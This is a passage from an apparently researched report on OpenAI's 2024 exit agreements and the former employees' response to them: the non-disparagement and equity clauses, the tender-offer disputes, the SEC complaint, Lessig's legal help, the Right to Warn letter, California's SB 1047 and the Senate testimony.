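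The non-disparagement clause made joint action even riskier. Complaining to a friend over dinner was probably safe, because the speaker was not trying to harm the company's reputation, but drafting a critical open letter with ten former colleagues would have been much harder to defend. The ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with current staff gave signers another reason not to warn people who were thinking of resigning. As a result, each departing employee faced the papers and the seven-day deadline without knowing how others had responded.

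Kwon told employees that the equity provision had been in place since 2019, the year OpenAI created its business arm, so it affected several years of departing staff. Hedley, who left in 2018, would not have faced it, but many of the early employees who later became critics would have. The agreement only partly explains why former staff stayed silent. Some had no complaint, and others would have kept quiet to protect friendships or their next job.

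### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. The user simeon_c later started an online discussion by proposing that donors reward Kokotajlo for refusing. Kokotajlo wrote there that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least."

Another user asked whether this percentage included the equity, and Kokotajlo confirmed that it did. If $1.7 million was 85 percent of the total, his family had about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it. He told the others that his family was doing fine.

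He refused because he wanted to remain able to criticize the company in future. He had no particular disclosure ready, was not yet sure what he would say, and was "a bit scared of media attention." He was willing to give up $1.7 million to be able to state an opinion about OpenAI and tell people about the exit agreement. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

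Whether this was a good use of the money depends on what he would have done with it otherwise. One participant asked the others to assume he would have given it to good causes. Another replied that his refusal was worth it even then, because signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should disqualify someone from leadership in AI safety. A third objected that ordinary non-disclosure agreements are common and harmless, and that the problem was secret promises not to criticize, because others may mistake the silence for approval.

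The discussion also shows how well the secrecy had worked. One participant assumed Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which employees normally lose when they quit, and later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal." Someone else suggested paying for a lawsuit instead of compensating Kokotajlo, because a court ruling against the practice could free every former employee at once, including people donors would never hear about.

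### From the first Vox report to the release

Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. It described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy and the threat to vested equity, and used Kokotajlo as its example. OpenAI had not answered questions before publication. Afterwards a spokesperson said the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

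On Saturday Altman posted an apology on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about canceling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that the team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him. To accept the offer, people who feared retaliation would have had to identify themselves to the chief executive. The offer also covered only those who had signed, which left out Kokotajlo.

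Piper spent part of that weekend reading the Aestas agreement. On Sunday night she reached the signature page, dated 10 April 2023, which had three signatures, all Altman's. On Monday, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reported the promised change to the paperwork.

Vox published the documents with Piper's second article on Wednesday 22 May. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me." But he had signed the letter that made vested units conditional on a release. The General Release listed Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as its signer. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized in reply for the distress but did not answer the question.

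Altman's signatures do not prove that he knew about the clause, because chief executives sign long contracts on their lawyers' advice and he may not have read this one closely. But his claim is true only if nobody in OpenAI's legal department, human resources or leadership told him in five years about an unusual threat that staff were using on departing colleagues. This is possible but not very likely. Kwon's ignorance is harder to believe, because the sentence in his letter was short and plain. Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew.

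OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat could still have influenced departing staff, since the company would have no reason to carry it out if nearly everyone signed.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." By this account, Kokotajlo had never lost his units. OpenAI reversed its policy in six days, after the provision had drawn almost no public attention for about five years.

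### Who was still bound

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the former employee. OpenAI's standard release contained no such promise, so people with a mutual clause had probably negotiated their own terms, which senior staff were in the best position to do. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company did not publish how many people it left out or who they were, and they may have been among those who knew most about its leadership.

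The release did not restore the legal claims that signers had given up. It was also a promise rather than a new contract. A court would probably hold OpenAI to that promise if a former employee had relied on it in speaking out, but the clauses in the Aestas agreement were still in force that week.

All former employees, whether or not they had signed, still had to protect confidential information. The General Release defined this broadly enough to include policies, forecasts, staffing and operating procedures, and the agreements that employees signed on joining imposed similar duties. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests those agreements as one possible reason the criticisms that former staff published in June 2024 contained so few specifics. A former safety researcher could now call OpenAI reckless, but could not safely describe the test or meeting that had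 led to that opinion.

### The dispute over tender offers

OpenAI's message also did not mention tender offers. A former employee wrote to the company in late May that he and others could not yet "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity." He asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) on 11 June. Another employee had resigned the week before and written in the company's internal chat that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken." He asked how Altman could expect people to trust him with AGI after threatening departing employees.

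OpenAI had held three rounds of sales since 2021. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only $2 million, typically several months later. OpenAI's stated aim was to hold one round a year. At that rate, someone with $10 million in vested units could sell everything in one round while employed but would need five years after leaving.

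OpenAI excluded former employees who had joined competitors from the official offers, and they had to sell through separately arranged deals. OpenAI said the law requires a company to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is a reasonable concern about people who work for Google or Anthropic, but it does not explain a lower limit on how much people who left for a university or a nonprofit could sell.

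Former staff worried most about a clause that let OpenAI buy out a departed employee at any time for "Fair Market Value." They had filed a tax form valuing their units at $0 when they received them, and some asked whether the company could now take the units for nothing. That tax value does not determine what the units are worth years later, when investors are buying them at a valuation above $80 billion. OpenAI said it had never bought anyone out at $0, but the Aestas agreement gave it wide discretion, and most former employees could not afford a long dispute about the price.

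An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former staff had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure." Most of the complaints, however, were about access and limits, not price. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball but was far from the only private company to do so. Other lawyers told CNBC that its treatment of people who joined competitors could be legally problematic, especially in California.

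About a week later OpenAI conceded most of these points in a document sent through the software it uses to administer equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported the new terms.

| Issue | Earlier practice | Policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a former employee could sell | $2 million in at least two rounds, against $10 million for current staff | The same limit as current staff |
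| Former employees at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | The same terms as other former employees |
| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at the company's sole discretion | OpenAI promised not to enforce it and to revise its documents |
| More equity for sale than buyers want | No published rule | Current staff have priority |
| Rounds for donating equity to charity | Former employees could be excluded | Not mentioned |

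The next large sale came in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that each participant could sell up to $10 million, with priority for current employees if too many people wanted to sell. These terms matched the new policy OpenAI had promised in June.

Former staff still depended on OpenAI to arrange a sale of their equity. In July 2026, a former researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his locked-up OpenAI equity, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth." Ho did not complain of retaliation, but people in his position have a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if no contract requires it.

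### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, received a complaint about OpenAI's agreements in the summer of 2024. A lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, dated 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made both public on 13 July. Because the whistleblowers stayed anonymous, it is unclear whether any belonged to the group that had by then begun to speak out together.

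They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can be enough to break the rule, so OpenAI's usual defense, that it had never carried out its threats, would not by itself have shown that it complied.

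The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024), listed four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees gave up the money that Congress intended to reward and compensate whistleblowers.

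The published General Release partly supports these allegations. Its non-disparagement paragraph has no exception for voluntary reports to the SEC, and signers needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose proprietary information. However, under another paragraph, nothing in the agreement stops a signer from giving information to a state or federal agency. OpenAI could have relied on that paragraph to answer the complaints about non-disparagement and consent.

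The loss of whistleblower awards is harder to explain away. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and signers waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. OpenAI could still have argued that the waiver covered only compensation for an employee's own claims, not rewards for tips. The complaint also covered employment agreements, whose wording may have been stricter.

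Even a complete victory at the SEC would have helped safety researchers only in part, because the rule protects reports about possible violations of securities law. A researcher who thought OpenAI had rushed the tests of a new model would have been covered only if the report also concerned something like misleading investors. The whistleblowers' lawyer tried to close this gap by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed federal agencies to reduce the technology's risks. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

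### Letters from Congress

Five U.S. senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They first asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. They also asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could be used to punish staff for raising concerns, for example by excluding them from tender offers. Two months earlier, almost nobody outside the company had known about either practice.

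Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican who had long worked on whistleblower protection, had received a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, his office shared it with the Associated Press, and he said that the agreements "must change." On 1 August he asked OpenAI for its revised contracts, the number of SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities. If staff had needed the company's permission to speak to regulators, OpenAI should have had records of people asking for it.

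Kwon answered the five senators on 31 July. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, summarized his reply in a letter to Altman on 8 August. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, told employees in May, and sent a follow-up message and updated the relevant documents in July. He also described an anonymous hotline, opened in March 2024, and a handbook that allowed staff to report concerns to any government agency.

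The "all" in this summary is broader than the May release, which excluded people with mutual clauses. Either OpenAI had since released them too, or the summary omitted the exception. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of both messages, which would have settled the point. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract, since a handbook that permits disclosures is little use to someone who has signed a stricter agreement.

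No law required OpenAI to answer any of these letters. Grassley was then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could not issue a subpoena on his own. OpenAI had already given up the terms that caused the most anger, which left Congress with less reason to go further.

No SEC enforcement action over the exit agreements has become public. The agency rarely confirms or denies investigations, so it may have investigated privately. The complaint may have prompted the follow-up message and revised documents of July 2024, although the timing fits a response to the senators equally well. OpenAI withdrew the terms before anyone challenged them in court, so no court has ruled on whether they were legal.

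## Shared legal counsel and the Right to Warn letter

Soon after Vox reported on the exit agreements in May 2024, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard Law School professor, offered Kokotajlo free legal help. Lessig had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked documents about the social harm done by Facebook's platform. Kokotajlo accepted, and gave Lessig's name to other former employees who contacted him and felt as he did. Kokotajlo described this on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site that also interviewed Lessig.

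Kokotajlo was an obvious person to write to because he had refused to sign the exit agreement and so could discuss its terms, which people who had signed could not safely mention.

Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he now represented 15 former OpenAI employees, up from ten when he wrote about them for CNN the week before. The earlier figure may have been 11, since thezvi counted Kokotajlo and ten others in a summary of the CNN piece. Publicity probably brought in some of the new clients. Others may have wanted help with their equity, since the dispute over tender offers became public at about the same time.

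### What a shared lawyer could offer

People who signed the exit agreement could tell only a few others about its terms, including a lawyer. Fifteen people could not safely compare their exit papers with one another, but each could show them to Lessig, who could then see how OpenAI had treated all of them. He had to keep each client's information confidential, but with the clients' permission he could tell them that others had the same problem, or introduce them to each other. He could also speak for people who did not want to be named. How much of this he did is unknown, because he would not discuss his advice.

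OpenAI's release of 23 May left some former employees with legal questions. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email freeing him from his non-disparagement clause, but noticed that he still had no permission to say the clause had existed. He said nothing in public until the company gave him permission. Beth Barnes, whose organization METR tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email from OpenAI was unclear. Both described this in online comments that thezvi collected. Neither mentioned being a client of Lessig's, but his clients probably had similar questions.

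Lessig based his main legal argument on California wage law, which he said treats vested options as wages. An employer cannot withhold earned wages until the worker signs something new. On this reading, a departing researcher could refuse the exit agreement and keep the equity. Lessig allowed an exception for employees who agree to further restrictions. OpenAI could have replied that its staff held units in Aestas, not options, and that the contract governing those units let the company cancel them. Lessig thought the law "pretty clear" and expected OpenAI to concede eventually.

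In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, a lawyer from outside California reached a similar conclusion from general contract law. The lawyer argued that one side can't impose new terms without giving something in return, and that staff already had a right to their vested units. The lawyer had not seen the contracts, and warned that OpenAI could have made the ban on criticism enforceable by offering something small, such as a promise not to disparage the employee.

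Readers of the post disagreed about whether free legal help was worth organizing. One objected that former OpenAI staff could coordinate and hire their own lawyers, and another guessed that a first opinion would cost only a few thousand dollars. Others answered that many people would never question an agreement they had signed because they wanted a quiet life, and that a free public analysis might persuade them to speak. Lessig's growing client list fits the second view. Many of his clients could presumably have paid for advice earlier, but they came forward once a former colleague recommended a lawyer who already knew the contract.

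Lessig said he was looking at every legal option, including a lawsuit against OpenAI, and was also considering legislation. He hoped the company would make both unnecessary by freeing its former staff to talk. A threat to sue on behalf of 15 people was more credible than a threat on behalf of one, and OpenAI could not end it by settling quietly with a single person. But his clients still worried about personal liability, which Lessig called "the concern everybody has had," even though he believed Kokotajlo was already free to speak.

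A lawyer could do less about the other reasons for silence. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and the wish to remain a neutral expert had held back more criticism than the non-disparagement clause had. An AI company can lose interest in working with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff, and may not have to break any contract to do either.

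The arrangement outlasted that summer. In April 2025 Lessig asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief from 12 former employees, Fortune reported.

### The case for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 18 days after the Vox report, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They began with risks that the companies had acknowledged, including deeper inequality, manipulation, loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. They quoted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on these risks in footnotes.

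The signers' main argument was that AI companies knew much more than outsiders about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, the signers argued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

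Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising their concerns with anyone but the company, which might itself be failing to act on them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not solve the problem because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

The signers also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of this kind, and it had failed to remove Altman half a year earlier. Some of the same people later campaigned to keep the nonprofit in control, which is consistent with this doubt because a safeguard can be too weak to rely on by itself and still be worth keeping. But in June 2024 the signers were asking for employee rights and had no proposal about who should control OpenAI.

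### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that barred criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit." OpenAI had promised much of this less than two weeks earlier, but "hindering" would cover shutting a critic out of a tender offer as well as canceling equity. The principle mattered at other companies too. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to a discussion of similar terms in its severance agreements, writing that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which advises AI employees who want to raise concerns.

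The second principle was a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to bring concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but people who use a company's hotline usually have to trust the company not to identify them. The signers wanted staff to be able to check that they were anonymous.

The third was a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns about risks with the public, the board, regulators and outside experts, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

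The fourth principle caused most of the controversy. It would commit a company not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that nobody should release more than necessary, and that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, employees would be free to go to the public. A company could therefore protect most of its secrets by setting up a process that worked. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler argued that this was the purpose of the letter.

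The signers did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If each employee decides alone, the company has little protection against someone's mistaken judgment, but if the company decides, the promise does very little for employees.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave the example of OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks from its models. He thought it was well drafted, but said commercial pressure might leave the responsible teams too little time to carry it out. An employee who noticed this could report it only to the company, and one who went public might lose their job and be sued for damages. Under the contracts they signed on joining, OpenAI staff had also risked losing vested equity if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited OpenAI with recently retracting that clause.

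### Who signed

News reports disagreed about the signers. Gazetteer SF called all six anonymous signers former employees, although four of them still worked at OpenAI, and VentureBeat left Carroll Wainwright off its list. The signature lines on the letter give these numbers:

| Company | Status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Former | 5 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright, Ziegler) | 2 |
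| OpenAI | Current | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Former | 1 (Ramana Kumar) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Current | 1 (Neel Nanda) | 0 |
| Total | 8 former, 5 current | 7 | 6 |

Nanda had also worked at Anthropic. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not among its 13 signatories.

The four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter made up about half a percent of OpenAI's staff, and all four signed anonymously. Seven months earlier, more than 700 employees had signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but signing that letter was much safer because it supported the chief executive. Few employees were willing to join a public criticism in June, even anonymously, but that does not mean nearly everyone else was content.

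Lessig's clients overlapped with the letter's signers. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, covers his work for "some of those employees." The letter had 11 signers from OpenAI, and thezvi also counted 11 Lessig clients at the time of the CNN piece. Perhaps his first clients were those 11 signers, in which case Gazetteer SF was wrong to call them all former employees. By the time he had 15 clients, at least four had not signed the letter. If all 15 had left the company, at least eight had not signed.

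Sutskever and Leike did not sign the letter either. Nanda did, although he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every leading AI company, not only OpenAI.

### Who organized it

An Associated Press story in Newsday named Ziegler and Kokotajlo as two of the organizers. Kokotajlo had just left OpenAI in protest. Ziegler had left three years earlier, and said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight. He had since worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and at METR, which may have helped him find signers outside OpenAI, though nobody has said so. It is also unclear who wrote the letter.

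The organizers prepared the press carefully. The New York Times had the story first, and the version in the NZ Herald includes interviews with Kokotajlo, Saunders and Lessig, a photograph of Kokotajlo, and replies from OpenAI and Microsoft. The group must have contacted the newspaper before the letter appeared, since a reporter could hardly have gathered all this afterward. The Times counted nine current and former OpenAI employees rather than 11, perhaps because two people joined late. The Associated Press and the New York Post, in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024), both quoted Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI and others had "bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach." The Associated Press took it from a written statement, which the organizers had probably sent to several newsrooms. The letter's website had a separate email address for journalists, and several signers posted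 their own explanations on X.

There is much less evidence about how the group communicated in private. The Times wrote that the group's members had "rallied in recent days," and AIWI's later case study found that little is publicly known about how the coalition formed. None of this coverage mentions an alumni chat group, a mailing list or regular meetings. The signers must have communicated privately to agree on a text and collect signatures from people whose names they were keeping secret, but a shared document and a few phone calls would have been enough.

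They also had contacts independent of OpenAI. Several signers, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Kokotajlo had discussed his refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The reporter Kelsey Piper was in touch with about half a dozen former employees before OpenAI released them from their agreements, and all of them later told her they had been released. Former staff could therefore learn a lot about one another's situations without belonging to any group.

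Kokotajlo said in August that the departures were not coordinated, which is consistent with all this. People left separately, for their own reasons, and some of them organized afterward. In June the signers announced a website and two email addresses, but no organization, officers or membership. By 2026 Ziegler and Saunders were working at Anthropic, Nanda was still at Google DeepMind, and Hilton and Kokotajlo were running separate nonprofits.

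### Objections and replies

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts Hard Fork, complained that the signers offered few specifics. The one concrete case in the Times story came from Kokotajlo, who said that in 2022, almost two years earlier, Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft had not first asked a joint safety board for approval. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

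A harsher commentary from CASMI, an AI safety center at Northwestern University, called it "baffling" that former employees worried about a piece of paper they had signed instead of warning people about real harms, and urged them to speak out at once. That is unfair to Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up his equity for the freedom to speak. It also overlooks the confidentiality agreements that still applied to everyone, so employees asking for permission to disclose details couldn't easily use those details to show why they needed it.

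Kokotajlo's answer was less convincing. When Newton told him on Hard Fork that ordinary users had trouble seeing how ChatGPT could end the world, he replied that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI. If he is right, inside information matters less than the signers claimed. Hilton's example doesn't have this problem, because outsiders can't learn from public sources whether a company gave its safety testers enough time.

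Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and later led its Mission Alignment team, objected to the demand about confidential information. He supported some form of whistleblower protection but called the letter "a serious error," because it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they thought right. He wrote that employees had long been free to discuss AI's dangers in public, often with their leaders' support, as long as they kept the company's secrets. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they might publish those secrets. He would have preferred a request limited to discussing risks without confidential material.

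Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. Colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches knowing that she might delay them, because they wanted to hear about serious problems and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people will listen to someone who can object inside the company, but it does not address Achiam's main worry, which was about disclosures to the public. thezvi thought "carte blanche" was an exaggeration, because the signers wanted staff to try an internal process first, but he still judged that the fourth principle went too far and would do more harm than good.

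Achiam was probably right that fear of leaks would make some colleagues more guarded, and no promise against retaliation could prevent that. His description of OpenAI as a place where people could criticize freely is harder to accept, because the company had just withdrawn a lifelong ban on criticism by former staff, and all four current employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

The signers' ties to effective altruism also drew suspicion, because critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. Ziegler answered that the group also cared about fairness, misuse, job losses and manipulation. Hilton hoped for support from people who study the harms of existing AI systems. The four principles apply to any of these risks, so a reader who thinks human extinction is far-fetched could still accept them.

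### The companies' response

OpenAI did not take up the principles in its public reply. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, pointed to the anonymous hotline and gave a general statement about safety and debate. The company repeated that statement almost word for word to Goldman in August. OpenAI also told reporters about regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. These gave current employees more ways to raise concerns internally, but did not help former staff or anyone who wanted to reach a regulator anonymously. Google declined to comment.

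Ziegler told CNN that outsiders still could not tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’ and calls for whistleblower protections*.

OpenAI went somewhat further that October by publishing its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI welcomed the publication as a step that other major AI companies had not taken as of January 2026, but warned that the protection against retaliation might not be legally binding. Lawmakers took up some of the signers' demands in a California law and a federal bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the California law, and LawAI traces the federal bill partly to the dispute over the exit agreements.

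## Testimony and letters on AI legislation

The Right to Warn signers had asked AI companies for promises, and OpenAI did not take up their four principles. Lawmakers were quicker to respond. On 18 June 2024, two weeks after the letter appeared, a committee of the California State Assembly considered a bill on advanced AI. The committee's own analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opens with the first three paragraphs of the letter. (It calls the signers OpenAI employees, overlooking the two from Google DeepMind.)

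### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 that February. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth as many operations.

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with any sensitive parts removed, and make sure it could shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have needed an outside audit every year. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from an event such as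 a cyberattack on infrastructure, or comparable disasters. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. They could also report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law." The protection extended to corporate officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

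That clause about lawful but dangerous conduct is the best evidence that former staff influenced legislation. The version before the committee in June protected only employees who reported that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. The final text also closed the gap in whistleblower law that the Right to Warn signers had complained about. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she helped add the protections because industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). She may have had Vox's reports on the exit agreements in mind as much as the letter, but those reports also depended on former employees.

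Kokotajlo supported the bill partly because of these protections. He believed that if it had been in force in 2022, it would have prevented Microsoft's test of an OpenAI model in India or led an employee to report the test promptly. This is doubtful, because GPT-4 was far too small to be covered if the committee's estimate was right. The committee also thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, so a report about it would probably not have been protected either.

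### OpenAI's opposition and the replies

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the aim of safe development but argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate advanced models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few available experts. He also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. He did not mention the whistleblower protections.

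Saunders and Kokotajlo answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They listed the exit agreements, the India test, a security breach and the loss of senior safety researchers as reasons not to rely on the company's word. They added that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and that most of what the bill required was already in voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

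They had a good reply to the warning about an exodus, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, and a company could not escape it by moving its office to Texas. But the two did not address the concern of a member of Congress, whom Kwon had also quoted, who feared that companies would not release models in California. They also did not explain how state officials would find enough experts on biological weapons. They dismissed the federal alternatives as inadequate, mainly because none of them protected whistleblowers and Congress was unlikely to act in time.

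The two had also moderated their demands since June, when both had asked for freedom to go public if other processes failed. They praised the bill for "only protecting disclosures to government officials," which they saw as a fair balance with companies' intellectual property. Only two of the 11 current and former OpenAI employees who had signed in June signed this letter.

On 9 September, a larger group of around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement that it was feasible for companies to test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm, and that they should do so. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named three signers, one of whom, Jan Leike, had worked at OpenAI. It gave no totals by company. Leike was by then at Anthropic, which had concluded that the amended bill would probably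 do more good than harm, so he was no longer opposing his own employer. Lessig, the lawyer for the former OpenAI staff, backed the bill separately with a group of academics.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting in his veto message that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The veto also blocked the bill's whistleblower protections, although big technology companies had hardly mentioned them in their long letters of opposition.

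### Testimony to the U.S. Senate

On 17 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Saunders testified in Washington before a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. He was one of four witnesses with experience inside AI companies. Another was Helen Toner, who had been an OpenAI director but never an employee.

Saunders's most serious allegation was about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he described "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had done so, or give dates or technical details. Unlike the Right to Warn letter, his testimony made a first-hand claim about a particular weakness, which OpenAI could have confirmed or denied from its own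 records.

Saunders also thought it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years," or by September 2027. His example was an international computer science competition for which he had trained for years as a teenager. OpenAI's new o1 model had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own. Success in one competition is weak evidence about most human jobs, and Saunders acknowledged that significant gaps remained. He also worried that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing.

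Toner (2024) told senators in written testimony that many people inside the leading AI companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three years. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." According to her, some companies did only as much safety work as they could fit in before a set launch date, when they should have waited to launch until they met a safety standard.

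Both wanted outside checks on companies' safety work and better legal protection for employees who report dangers. Saunders added that insiders needed a clear point of contact in government. They submitted separate testimony, and there is no evidence that they planned it together. But Saunders presented himself partly as a representative of others, attaching the full Right to Warn letter and saying that he "and other employees who resigned" doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time.

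### The federal whistleblower bill

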